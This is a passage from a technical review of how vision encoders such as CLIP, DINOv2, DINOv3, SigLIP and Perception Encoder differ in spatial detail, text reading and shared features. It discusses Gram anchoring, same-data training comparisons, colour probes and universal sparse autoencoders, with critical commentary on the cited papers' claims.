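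4. Scale every patch token to length 1 and compute the cosine similarity between each pair of tokens. A 256-pixel crop has 256 patches, so each network produces a 256 × 256 table of similarities, called a Gram matrix.
5. Penalise the student for differences between the two tables.
6. Every 10,000 steps, replace the Gram teacher with the current version of the main teacher.

If the rows of $X_S$ are the student's patch tokens and those of $X_G$ the Gram teacher's, the penalty is

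$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. This is why the tokens themselves can still change. If training rotates all of the student's tokens by the same rotation $R$, for example, the table stays the same, because $(X_S R)(X_S R)^{\top} = X_S X_S^{\top}$.

The segmentation score rose from 50.3 to 53.6 with a Gram teacher at normal resolution and to 55.7 with one at double resolution. Depth error fell from 0.307 metres to 0.285 and 0.281 metres respectively, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.0%. Much of the improvement appeared within the first 10,000 steps. A Gram teacher taken from step one million worked less well because its tokens had already lost their local structure.

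Gram anchoring also made the loss on masked patches fall faster but had little effect on the class-token loss. This fits Siméoni and colleagues' explanation that the class-token loss had gradually come to dominate. DINOv3's training here used no captions, so patch tokens can lose spatial detail without them.

### Spatial detail in the middle layers of Perception Encoder

If training an encoder to summarise a picture blurs its patch tokens, the tokens should still be sharp in the layers before the summary forms. Bolya and colleagues found this in Perception Encoder, which they trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures and then 22 million captioned videos. They tested every layer of this and other encoders on segmentation, depth and *tracking*, which follows an object through a video by matching patch tokens from frame to frame. Each table cell gives the best layer's score, then the last layer's.

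| Encoder | Tracking (best / last) | Segmentation (best / last) | Depth error (best / last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | 39.4 / 37.1 | 39.4 / 38.3 | 0.366 / 0.397 |
| SigLIP | 48.7 / 36.3 | 40.1 / 38.3 | 0.339 / 0.369 |
| SigLIP 2 | 51.4 / 45.3 | 44.0 / 42.9 | 0.306 / 0.329 |
| DINOv2 | 58.5 / 58.5 | 48.7 / 48.4 | 0.279 / 0.290 |
| Perception Encoder | 56.8 / 42.8 | 41.5 / 38.6 | 0.249 / 0.309 |
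| Perception Encoder, spatial | 61.5 / 61.5 | 49.3 / 48.9 | 0.262 / 0.275 |

At its best layer, Perception Encoder estimates depth better than DINOv2 and nearly equals it on tracking. It remains seven points behind on segmentation.

Tracking, which matches patches directly, worked best at layer 32 of 50. Up to that layer, each patch token takes its information mostly from nearby patches. At layer 33, a few background tokens begin to store information about the whole picture, and every other token draws on them. Bolya and colleagues describe the last 18 layers as a decoder for global information. Those layers still help with some tasks, since depth peaked at layer 39 and segmentation at layer 44.

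Ordinary CLIP models gain less from their middle layers. Using the best layer of OpenAI's CLIP instead of the last improves its scores by only about two points on tracking and one on segmentation, so Perception Encoder's training recipe also matters. Bolya and colleagues built the recipe up one change at a time from a standard CLIP, and the best layer's score for detecting objects rose by almost 10 points. Increasing the picture resolution in stages helped considerably, as did random crops, flips and colour changes. A larger batch and a different optimiser didn't improve the score, although both help the model fit CLIP's loss.

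Perception Encoder's training recipe also includes a loss that doesn't use captions. For a sixteenth of each batch, the team hides some of the patches and trains the output tokens at those positions to match the output tokens from the complete image. This resembles DINOv2's loss on masked patches, so we can't attribute what Perception Encoder learns to captions alone. It also has more parameters than DINOv2 and was trained on far more images.

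Further training can move the spatial detail to the end of the network. For the spatial version, the team trained the last layer to reproduce the features of the model's own 41st layer, with 75% of the patches hidden. This alone worked well for depth and segmentation but not for tracking, so they added a loss that trains the similarities between patches to match a target from SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects. This loss has the same form as Gram anchoring. The spatial version scores 49.3 on segmentation, well above any layer of the original, so the extra training must have added information as well as moving what was already there. SAM's training on object outlines is a likely source.

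### Adding self-supervision to captions, and captions to DINOv3

SigLIP 2 combines language supervision with self-supervision. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VIP*, list it among the language-supervised models whose developers added DINO-style objectives to improve spatial detail. Bolya and colleagues note that it learns from a running-average teacher, as DINO does. In their table, SigLIP 2 beats SigLIP on all three tasks, and its tracking score drops about half as much between the best layer and the last, 6.1 points instead of 12.4.

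SigLIP 2 differs from SigLIP in more than its DINO-style losses. Its training also includes a language decoder that predicts text, and the version in the table was built for 512-pixel images rather than 384-pixel ones. A larger SigLIP 2 built for 384-pixel images still beats SigLIP's last layer on all three tasks, with a score of 41.3 on segmentation, so resolution is not the whole explanation. However, this model has almost three times as many parameters. The DINO-style losses probably help, but SigLIP 2 is still behind DINOv2 on every task.

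In the reverse experiment, a system called dino.txt keeps DINOv3 frozen, adds two transformer layers on top, and trains these layers and a text encoder to match images with captions. The loss compares each caption with a summary of the whole image, and Zhu and colleagues report that this dilutes the spatial detail that the new layers receive from DINOv3.

They correct this without any retraining. In the two added layers, they replace the usual attention weights between patches with

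$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{VV^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where the rows of $V$ are the frozen DINOv3 patch tokens and $d$ is their length. Each patch then takes information mainly from patches that DINOv3 represents as similar, usually on the same object. Zhu and colleagues say that the spatial cues "remain latent rather than vanishing entirely". That may be true, but the correction brings DINOv3's own tokens back in, so it would probably work even if the added layers had lost the detail completely.

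### Global information against spatial structure

Mixing a summary of the picture into its patch tokens should blur them directly. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Representation Alignment*, tried this with DINOv2 by adding a multiple of the class token $c$ to every patch token $p_i$:

$$p_i' = p_i + \alpha c$$

As $\alpha$ increased from 0 to 0.5, the ImageNet classification accuracy of a linear probe on the patch tokens rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. But the tokens became less useful for training an image generator, the task Singh and colleagues were studying. The training method, REPA, speeds up learning by making the generator's internal features match an encoder's patch tokens. The generator's error score worsened from 19.2 to 25.4.

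A simple case shows why. Suppose that all the vectors have length 1 and that $c$ is perpendicular to two patch tokens whose cosine similarity is $k$. After the mixing, their similarity is

$$k' = \frac{k + \alpha^2}{1 + \alpha^2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the cosine similarity of two patches on the same object rises from 0.6 to 0.68, and that of two unrelated patches rises from 0 to 0.2, so the difference shrinks from 0.6 to 0.48. Adding the same vector to every patch removes no information about them. A linear probe for depth could ignore the direction of $c$, but a method that compares tokens by cosine similarity can't. Singh and colleagues do the reverse and subtract part of the average patch token from every token, which makes the tokens more useful for training generators.

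They also compared 27 encoders. For each one, they measured how much more similar nearby patches are than distant ones:

$$\text{LDS} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{near}}[\cos(p_i, p_j)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{far}}[\cos(p_i, p_j)]$$

where "near" and "far" mean less or more than half the height of the patch grid. This measure had a correlation of 0.85 in absolute value with the generator's error, compared with 0.26 for ImageNet accuracy. Perception Encoder illustrates the pattern. The tokens of its largest version classify pictures much better than those of a small spatial version (82.8% against 53.1%), but they produced a worse generator.

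An encoder may therefore gain global information while losing spatial structure, or the reverse. But an encoder that is useful for training a generator isn't necessarily accurate on depth or object boundaries. An encoder could even score well on LDS if its tokens recorded only each patch's position, since nearby patches would then have similar tokens whatever they showed.

### Captions or the summary vector?

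Most of the evidence suggests that the loss on the summary vector causes spatial detail to fade towards the end of a network. The detail faded in DINOv3, which was trained without captions. It also faded in the last 18 layers of Perception Encoder and in the two layers that dino.txt adds to DINOv3. In DINOv3 and Perception Encoder, researchers could recover much of it from an earlier checkpoint or layer.

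However, a loss on the summary vector doesn't always produce poor patch tokens. The original DINO was trained with only this loss and did fairly well in El Banani and colleagues' tests. DINOv2 without its patch loss scored 44.2 on segmentation in Oquab and colleagues' test, while Perception Encoder's best layer scored 41.5, although the two set-ups differ. What the summary has to contain probably matters too. An encoder that has to recognise a picture from different crops benefits from representing the picture's parts in detail, while a caption seldom depends on exactly where an object ends. Stable Diffusion also learned from captions, but its loss covers every part of the picture, and it did well on depth and orientation.

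Depth and boundaries may therefore need different explanations. Perception Encoder's middle layers estimate depth better than DINOv2, so learning mainly from captions doesn't prevent an encoder from representing depth. Its best layer for segmentation still does much worse than DINOv2, and captions may be part of the reason.

A depth feature in DINOv2 could thus have a counterpart in a middle layer of a language-supervised encoder, which a map between the two encoders' final embeddings would miss. These probes don't test whether the comparison with captions uses depth. Gong and colleagues' retraining improved CLIP's distance judgements more when tested with a probe than when tested with captions, which suggests that the comparison with captions doesn't use much of this information. The released models also differ in size, training pictures and resolution, so measuring the effect of captions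 requires training both kinds of encoder on the same pictures.

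## CLIP and DINO trained on the same images

The published CLIP and DINO models learned from very different amounts of data. Counting repeats, OpenAI's CLIP processed 12.8 billion pictures during training, while the original DINO processed 384 million, all from ImageNet. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu and colleagues removed this difference by training both kinds of encoder on the same pictures.

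### Ten million pictures, with and without captions

Both encoders are ViT-B/16 vision transformers, a medium-sized design with 16-pixel patches. The team trained each one from scratch for 20 passes through the same 10 million pictures from DataComp, a public collection of captioned web pictures. Only CLIP received the captions. Both used the same optimiser and learning rate.

The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on these two encoders and on the official models.

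| Test | CLIP, same data (%) | DINO, same data (%) | Official CLIP (%) | Official DINO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (ten common categories) | 82.8 | 86.0 | 87.3 | 84.7 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 74.7 | 54.1 | 80.8 | 61.2 |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3 | 43.0 | 74.9 | 71.0 |
| Flowers (flower species) | 78.7 | 80.7 | 89.7 | 83.2 |

When CLIP and DINO are trained on the same images, they are almost tied on ImageNet, but CLIP is 20.6 points better at telling car models apart. The official CLIP leads the official DINO on cars by about as much (19.6 points), so the amount of data doesn't seem to explain the gap. On birds, CLIP's lead is larger when the training images are the same than it is between the official models, probably because the official DINO learned from ImageNet, which has dozens of bird categories.

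Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help an encoder make fine distinctions, but DINO does slightly better than CLIP on the flowers. The reason may be how the categories differ. Web captions for cars often give the make and model, which are hard to tell from a car's overall look because the same model comes in many colours. Flower species differ more in colour and petal shape, which an encoder can learn from pictures alone.

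DINO still encodes information about car models, despite its low score for cars. Stanford Cars has 196 categories, so 54.1% is about a hundred times better than guessing. A linear probe recovers less of this information from DINO than from CLIP.

Captions are only one of the differences between the two training methods in this experiment. DINO's loss compares crops of the same picture, usually after shifting their colours, and CLIP's doesn't. Each encoder processed about 200 million pictures, half as many as the official DINO but only a sixty-fourth as many as OpenAI's CLIP, so the results may understate what CLIP learns from captions at its usual scale.

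### Searching for disagreements in both directions

Liu and colleagues also searched for the pairs that Tong and colleagues' rule leaves out, which DINO rates as similar and CLIP doesn't. If $s_C$ is the cosine similarity of two pictures in CLIP and $s_D$ their similarity in DINO, the two sets of pairs are

$$G_1: \; s_C > 0.8 \text{ and } s_D < 0.5 \qquad\qquad G_2: \; s_D > 0.8 \text{ and } s_C < 0.5$$

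The example pairs from $G_1$ share a type of object or some printed text, and those from $G_2$ share colours or a visual style.

Searching in both directions avoids using one encoder as the standard for the other. However, a cosine of 0.8 may still indicate different degrees of similarity in the two encoders. As with MMVP, a few striking pairs also provide little evidence of how often the encoders disagree.

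In a small numerical check, Liu and colleagues made pictures that each contained a different letter or digit and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. The average was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP separates the characters more. For pictures of simple patterns such as grids, dots and checks, the averages were 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP. They take this as a sign that DINO is more sensitive to low-level visual structure.

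The result for patterns is weak, because a difference of 0.019 could easily come from the choice of patterns or the scale of the similarities. The result for letters is stronger. With distance measured as one minus the cosine, letters are on average 24% as far apart as patterns in DINO and 57% as far apart in CLIP. CLIP therefore spreads letters out more relative to patterns, regardless of the overall scale.

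Neither test involves colour or style. The patterns vary in structure, so the claim that DINO groups pictures by colour still rests on the example pairs. The letters don't test meaning, since an encoder could tell "A" from "B" by shape alone.

### Is DINO more or less sensitive to orientation?

Liu and colleagues also describe DINO as less affected than CLIP by changes in orientation. This is puzzling because GPT-4 listed "orientation and direction" first among the patterns it found in the image pairs that DINOv2 separates and CLIP confuses.

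One possible explanation is that the two teams used different models. Liu and colleagues trained a medium-sized encoder with the original DINO method, while Tong and colleagues used a larger, released DINOv2 model. DINOv2 adds a loss on masked patches, which could matter because it encourages the patch tokens to keep local detail.

But the distortions that DINO applies during training make the puzzle harder. The standard recipes for both DINO and DINOv2 flip crops horizontally at random, so the student often has to match the teacher's output for a mirrored view. This encourages the class token to stay the same whichever way a dog faces. CLIP's random crops don't have this effect. Liu and colleagues don't list the distortions they used, but with the standard ones, DINO should be less sensitive than CLIP to left and right. The same should be true of DINOv2.

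How the teams selected their pairs probably explains more. Both searched a huge number of pairs for extreme cases and then looked at how the images differed. DINO's similarity can stay high when an object faces another way if the colours and background match, which makes DINO seem to ignore orientation. Likewise, DINOv2's similarity for MMVP's two dogs may be low because of the breed or the background. Neither search varied orientation alone, so the same encoder could produce both kinds of pair.

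Both searches compared embeddings of whole pictures, but Tong and colleagues gave LLaVA the patch tokens when they added DINOv2. Mirroring a photograph of a dog moves its head to the other side of the patch grid, so the arrangement of the patch tokens shows which way the dog faces even if the class token barely changes. DINOv2 could therefore help a language model with direction even if its whole-image embedding doesn't encode it.

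A better test would mirror each picture and change nothing else. For an encoder $f$, a picture $x$ and its mirror image $Fx$, one could compute

$$r = \frac{1 - \cos(f(x), f(Fx))}{\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[1 - \cos(f(x), f(y))\right]}$$

where $y$ is a random other picture. The denominator corrects for encoders that give high similarities to everything, and a lower $r$ means less sensitivity to left and right. If the standard flips work as intended, $r$ should be lower for both DINO models than for CLIP. Until someone measures this, orientation is a poor example of a concept that DINO's embedding contains and CLIP's lacks, especially since Mostajabdaveh and Zhou could read left and right from CLIP's embedding in simple photographs.

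### Reading text with a language model attached

To see how the encoders affect a multimodal language model, Liu and colleagues built each one into LLaVA-1.5 and trained the two versions the same way. They tested both on VMCBench, which combines 20 sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures. They then repeated the test with Qwen2-7B as the language model in place of Vicuna-7B.

| Type of question | CLIP + Vicuna (%) | DINO + Vicuna (%) | CLIP + Qwen2 (%) | DINO + Qwen2 (%) |
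|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.2 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Text in pictures | 47.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| Average | 41.4 | 40.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 |

With Vicuna as the language model, the only clear difference is on questions about text in pictures, such as book covers and signs, where CLIP leads DINO by 7.5 points. With Qwen2, that lead falls to 3.8 points, but CLIP also gains a similar lead on general questions. The encoders were the same in both cases, so the size of a gap partly depends on how well the language model uses the encoder's output.

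Surprisingly, CLIP has no advantage on documents and charts, which also contain a lot of text. Both encoders receive images of only 224 × 224 pixels, and small print may be illegible at that size. The scores are low for multiple-choice questions, so the two versions may be tied because neither could read most of the documents.

The form of the language supervision seems to matter little. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's gave an average of 40.8%, and using a frozen Vicuna as the text encoder gave 40.5%, compared with 41.4% for ordinary CLIP. Both are about equal to DINO's average of 40.7%. But the team reports only averages for these two versions, so both may still be better than DINO at reading text.

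### Two billion pictures and up to seven billion parameters

Ten million pictures is a very small training set by current standards. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison with 2 billion captioned pictures from MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP's data and training. They trained CLIP on the pictures and captions, and Web-DINO on the pictures alone, using the DINOv2 recipe. They trained each encoder on every picture once.

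The team then froze each encoder, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B and tested it on 16 sets of questions. The table gives the average score for the four sets about text and charts and for the four "vision-centric" sets, which ask about things like counting and depth. The vision-centric sets include MMVP, which was built from CLIP-blind pairs. Each cell gives Web-DINO's score, then CLIP's.

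| Parameters (billion) | Text and charts (%) | Vision-centric (%) | MMVP pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 / 36.5 | 55.6 / 54.2 | 37.3 / 37.3 |
| 2 | 26.8 / 36.1 | 56.4 / 55.0 | 38.0 / 37.3 |
| 3 | 28.3 / 36.8 | 58.7 / 55.4 | 42.7 / 35.3 |
| 5 | 30.2 / 34.9 | 59.8 / 54.8 | 44.7 / 39.3 |
| 7 | 31.4 / 35.3 | 61.5 / 55.4 | 48.0 / 39.3 |

Web-DINO improves with size on all three measures, while CLIP hardly improves on any. The smallest models tie on MMVP, so training without captions doesn't by itself make an encoder better at CLIP-blind pairs. The largest Web-DINO solves only 13 more of the 150 pairs than the largest CLIP, but Web-DINO's score rises with each increase in model size, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

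CLIP's lead on text and charts shrinks from 13 points to 4. Training the largest Web-DINO on 8 billion images instead of 2 billion raised its score further, from 31.4% to 39.4%. Fan and colleagues report that this closed the gap with a CLIP model of the same size.

The published models left the most doubt about how captions affect the representation of depth and object boundaries. When both were trained on the same 2 billion images, the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO scored 49.1 on segmentation and CLIP scored 44.8. Web-DINO's depth error was 0.380 metres and CLIP's was 0.450. CLIP's last layer doesn't explain the whole gap in depth error, because a probe that reads four layers still gave 0.339 metres for Web-DINO and 0.433 for CLIP. Smaller models showed the same pattern.

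However, the advantage depends on how long training lasts. After 8 billion images, Web-DINO's segmentation score fell to 42.1 and its depth error rose to 0.491 metres, both worse than CLIP's after 2 billion. The longer training improved Web-DINO's ability to read text but made its patch tokens less useful for spatial tasks. This looks like the loss of local detail that Gram anchoring prevents in DINOv3.

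### Pictures that contain text

Fan and colleagues suspected that Web-DINO learned to read because so many web pictures contain text. They first tested this by training it on ImageNet, where most pictures show objects. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 4.9%, and the 3-billion version did no better. The same two sizes scored 9.4% and 17.1% when trained on web pictures.

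They then changed the share of training pictures that contained text. They used SmolVLM2, a small multimodal language model, to select pictures with readable text, which left 50.3% of the collection. A stricter filter for charts, tables and documents left 1.3%. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO on each selection for 2 billion views, so under the stricter filter the encoder saw each of about 26 million pictures roughly 77 times.

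| Encoder and training pictures | ChartQA (%) | OCRBench (%) | TextVQA (%) | DocVQA (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO, all | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO, readable text | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 | 40.4 |

With the stricter selection, Web-DINO beats CLIP on average without training on captions, so an encoder can learn a good deal about printed text from images alone. But the two models no longer trained on the same data. CLIP used the full collection and might also improve with more charts. Web-DINO's biggest gain is on questions about charts, which test more than reading, and it still scores below CLIP on OCRBench. A language model also selected the images, so language had some influence on Web-DINO's training.

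But the selection lowered Web-DINO's average on general questions from 72.8% to 70.7%. MMVP pair accuracy dropped from 37.3% to 21.3% in the 1-billion-parameter version, although it rose slightly in the 2-billion version, from 38.0% to 40.0%.

Self-supervised methods also differ from one another. When Fan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter MAE on the full collection, it averaged 30.2% on text and charts, compared with 26.8% for Web-DINO. MAE may score higher because it has to fill in hidden parts of words, which requires getting the strokes right. So the lack of captions is only one possible reason for DINO's poor scores on text. These scores don't show whether an encoder represents what a word means, which is a separate question from whether a language model can work out the letters.

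### The usual colour of a grey banana

*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) tests whether CLIP or DINO encodes more about the usual colours of things, using pictures with the colour removed. DINO might encode more if it is more sensitive than CLIP to the colours in a picture, but CLIP might instead, because it learns from text and people can write that bananas are yellow.

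They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object, including 50 Pokémon characters. Each kind has one usual colour out of ten. They converted the pictures to greyscale and evened out the brightness, so that probes couldn't identify yellow objects by their paleness. They then trained linear probes on the average patch token to predict the usual colour. No kind of object appeared in both the training and the test set, so a probe might be trained on lemons and daffodils and then tested on bananas.

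| Encoder | Training signal | Usual colour correct (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 43.8 | 37.0–50.7 |
| SigLIP | Matching captions | 42.4 | 37.7–47.2 |
| CLIP | Matching captions | 41.5 | 38.4–44.6 |
| MAE | Pictures alone | 40.3 | 35.3–45.4 |

A fifth encoder, Swin-V2, scored 40.2%. Always guessing the most common colour would score 14%, so all five encoders carry information about usual colours. The differences between them are too small to mean much. Model size had a larger effect, as DINOv2's score rose from 41.8% in the smallest version to 48.0% in the largest.

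To check that greyscale conversion had removed the colour information, Chen and colleagues used photographs with artificially changed colours, such as a blue strawberry. On the greyscale versions, probes predicted the changed colour little better than always guessing the most common answer would, but they could still predict the object's usual colour.

This may not amount to knowing that bananas are yellow, because many green things have leaves and a probe could learn to answer "green" for a leafy texture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the signal comes through shape, texture and kind of object. They found that scores for colour and object recognition tended to rise in the same layers, though not exactly together.

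These published encoders were trained on different data, and the CLIP model uses larger patches than DINOv2, so the near-tie doesn't prove that captions make no difference. It does suggest that an object's usual colour is probably not a concept that only one kind of encoder has. The result also doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, whose examples concern the colours visible in a picture. An encoder can represent that bananas are usually yellow and still place a green banana closer to a lime.

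Chen and colleagues' other experiment shows that a failed probe doesn't prove an encoder lacks the information. The developers of mPLUG-Owl, a multimodal language model, had trained its CLIP encoder further. On greyscale pictures, probes identified the object 64.4% of the time with the original encoder but only 7.0% with the retrained one. Much of that accuracy returned when the team probed the vectors that a connecting network passes to the language model. The retrained encoder must still have contained information about the objects, in a form that a linear probe on the average patch token couldn't read.

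### Differences that survive equal data

CLIP and DINO probably still group pictures differently when trained on the same images. CLIP's advantage in recognising car models is consistent with the example pairs, because recognising a car's model means grouping red and blue cars of that model together. DINO still encodes much of what distinguishes the models, so this is better described as a difference in grouping than as a concept DINO lacks. A DINO feature for "red sports car" may have no exact counterpart in CLIP, even though both encoders represent redness and sports cars.

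DINO also keeps its advantage in spatial detail when both models are trained on the same images, at least until long training starts to reduce it. The advantage is mainly that probes can recover depth and boundaries more easily from DINO's patch tokens, though CLIP encodes some of both.

CLIP and DINO differ less consistently in how well they read text in images. CLIP does better when both learn from the same ordinary mix of web pictures, but larger models, longer training and more pictures of text all reduce its lead. Many of CLIP's text features may have no counterpart in a small DINO trained mostly on photographs of objects, but a large DINO trained on web pictures could have counterparts for quite a few of them.

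## One dictionary for three models: features that fire in only one of them

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on three models at once, then looked for features active in only one of them, rather than choosing properties to test in advance. The models were DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet's category labels.

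### Training one dictionary on three models

In the universal SAE, each model has its own encoder, which computes the feature activations, and its own dictionary, which turns them back into that model's activations. Each feature has the same meaning for all three models. If feature 100 stands for "yellow", any of the three encoders should activate it on a yellow patch, and each dictionary stores its own model's direction for yellow.

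One training step works like this:

1. Pick one of the three models at random, say SigLIP, and take its patch tokens for a batch of pictures.
2. Use SigLIP's encoder to compute 6,144 feature activations for each patch. Keep the $K$ largest and set the rest to zero.
3. From this one list, reconstruct the tokens of all three models for the same patches, using each model's own dictionary.
4. Add up the three reconstruction errors.
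5. Adjust SigLIP's encoder and dictionary to reduce the total.

If $A^{(j)}$ holds model $j$'s tokens, $D^{(j)}$ is its dictionary and $Z^{(i)}$ is the list computed from the chosen model $i$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \lVert A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)} D^{(j)} \rVert$$

DINOv2's dictionary changes only when DINOv2 is selected during training. The models come to share features because SigLIP's encoder has to produce a list that DINOv2's dictionary can use, and vice versa.

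The team used ImageNet pictures and the final layer of each model. SigLIP has no class token, so they left out the class tokens of the other two. The results therefore concern patch tokens, not whole-image embeddings. They resampled DINOv2's grid of patches so that each patch covers the same part of the picture in all three models.

Many of the features are easy to recognise. The 100 most important include the colours yellow and blue, birds against the sky, thin wiry objects, metal or rubber bolts, and the faces of animals in a group.

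### Firing entropy and co-firing

A feature *fires* on a patch when its activation is above a threshold. To find out whether a feature belongs to one model or to several, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often it fires in each model on ImageNet's validation pictures. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of the feature's firings, the *firing entropy* is

$$\text{FE} = -\frac{1}{\log 3} \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i$$

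Dividing by $\log 3$ makes the result run from 0, when only one model fires, to 1, when all three fire equally often. Some examples:

| Firings in the three models | Firing entropy |
|---|---|
| 500, 500, 500 | 1 |
| 500, 500, 0 | log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63 |
| 900, 50, 50 | 0.36 |
| 950, 25, 25 | 0.21 |
| 1,000, 0, 0 | 0 |

Over 1,000 of the 6,144 features were in the entropy peak near 1. A second peak was at about 0.6, close to the value for a feature that two models share equally. Few features had entropy between 0 and 0.2, where one model accounts for roughly 95% or more of the firings.

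Entropy compares only the number of firings. A feature that fires on 1,000 patches in each model has an entropy of 1 even if the three sets of patches do not overlap. The team also measured the *co-firing proportion*, the share of a feature's firings in one model that occur on patches where it fires in all three. If the three sets have 300 patches in common, the proportion is 0.3 for every model.

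The average proportion was 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.344 for SigLIP and 0.326 for the supervised ViT. For the 100 or so most important features, it was between 0.5 and 0.8. So even when two encoders share a feature in this dictionary, there are usually many patches where it fires in one encoder but not the other. Some of these features may be better described as grouped differently than as shared.

Thasarathan and colleagues infer from DINOv2's lower average that SigLIP and the supervised ViT share more concepts with each other, but this doesn't quite follow. A co-firing involves all three models, so for any one feature the number of co-firings is the same for each model, and the model with the lowest proportion is the one that fires most often. Counting the patches on which exactly two models fire would better test which pair is closer.

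They also found that features with more co-firings contribute more to reconstructing the models' activations. The correlation was 0.63 over all features and 0.89 over those with at least 1,000 co-firings. They conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. But part of the correlation comes from their measure of importance, which uses a feature's average activation. A feature that is active on many patches scores higher and also has more chances to co-fire.

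### The features found in only one model

The team then looked through the features with low entropy. They describe nine that fire only in DINOv2:

- Two follow lines that converge towards a vanishing point, such as the edges of a receding surface.
- Two respond to scenes at an angle, one for views from the left and one for views from the right.
- Two respond to depth. One is active on groups of objects at different distances, and the other on backgrounds that slope uphill.
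- Three respond to parts of solid shapes: the top face of a box, the corners of box-like objects and the brim of a dome.

The paper attributes the features that fire only in DINOv2 to its training on crops and hidden patches. It also describes the features for angled scenes as a sign of view invariance. That seems wrong, because an encoder with separate features for left and right views represents the viewpoint, which an invariant encoder would ignore.

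Three of the example features fire only in SigLIP. One fires on star shapes and on the word "star", or just some of its letters, on a bottle cap and a sign. Another fires on musical instruments and music notes. The third fires on the letter C. The first two resemble CLIP's multimodal neurons.

The team also used feature visualisation, as Goh and colleagues did for CLIP's neurons. For all three SigLIP features, the synthetic pictures contained both printed text and the thing it refers to. This is useful evidence because photographs of real instruments often include sheet music, so a feature might fire on the notes only because of what surrounds them.

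The same technique showed differences within shared features. Thasarathan and colleagues generated one picture per model for the same feature, and simple patterns such as curves were much larger in DINOv2's pictures than in those of the other two models. For a "brown grass" feature, some models' pictures also contained birds, a difference that would not be apparent from the label "brown grass" even though it would seem correct for all three models.

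### How training favours shared features

The loss makes features that belong to one model rare because it adds up the error across all three. For example, if a patch has room for one more active feature, one candidate might reduce the error by 0.4 in each model, while another might reduce DINOv2's error by 1.0 and leave the others unchanged. Training favors the first because it lowers the total error by 1.2 rather than 1.0. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that their training selects for concepts that all the models represent well. The small number of low-entropy features is therefore poor evidence that the three models have almost everything in common.

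The features that survive this selection are more convincing for the same reason. When SigLIP is the chosen model, the loss also counts how well its list reconstructs DINOv2's tokens. SigLIP's encoder would therefore reduce the loss by activating the feature for converging lines whenever SigLIP's tokens indicate that the feature is active in DINOv2. If it almost never does so, SigLIP's final patch tokens probably contain little that a linear encoder can use to detect such lines. This is somewhat like a failed linear probe, except that nobody had to choose the property in advance.

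The test is weaker than a dedicated probe, though, because only $K$ features can be active on a patch. SigLIP's tokens might contain a trace of the lines that is too faint to be among the $K$ strongest features. The encoder also receives only the final layer, and depth probes often work better on the middle layers of language-supervised encoders. It would therefore be too strong to say that SigLIP does not encode DINOv2's nine features.

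How many features fire in only one model also depends on the images. On photographs of textures, the same dictionary's distribution of entropies had three peaks instead of two, and the extra peak consisted of features that fire in only one model. Some of these may only appear specific to one model, since a feature that fires just once in the whole collection has an entropy of 0. But such features may be rare on ImageNet partly because most of its pictures are of objects and contain little text. A dictionary trained on web pages might well contain more features like the three from SigLIP.

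There are also only twelve example features, which Thasarathan and colleagues chose and named by looking at pictures. They don't report how many features belong to each model, and they give no examples that belong only to the supervised ViT. Their evidence supports the claim that DINOv2 has some geometric features that the other two models lack, at least in this dictionary, but it doesn't establish that geometry is typical of what only DINOv2 represents.

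### Would another dictionary contain the same features?

If the features reflect the models rather than one training run, a separate SAE trained on DINOv2 alone should find many of the same directions. Thasarathan and colleagues trained such an SAE for each model. They paired each SAE's directions one-to-one with those in the shared dictionary, choosing the pairing with the highest overall similarity, and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5.

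| Model | Variance explained by the shared dictionary (%) | Features with a match in the separate SAE (%) | Average cosine, 1,000 features that co-fire most |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 77 | 26 | 0.65 |
| SigLIP | 61 | 23 | 0.40 |
| Supervised ViT | 59 | 38 | 0.52 |

Between 23% and 38% of the features had a match. This is clearly better than chance, since random vectors produced no matches. But a cosine of 0.5 is a generous standard because it allows an angle of up to 60° between the two directions.

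Thasarathan and colleagues interpret the unmatched features as concepts that joint training can find but separate training can't. SAEs may instead be unstable, so that even two trained on the same model would contain partly different features. A comparison with random vectors can't distinguish between these explanations. A better baseline would be the match rate between two separate SAEs for DINOv2 that differ only in their random starting values. If that rate were also about 26%, the mismatch would not be evidence for an effect of joint training.

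The features that co-fire most often matched better than the rest, so features that fire in only one model may match worse. It would be easy and quite informative to check whether DINOv2's own SAE has a direction for converging lines.

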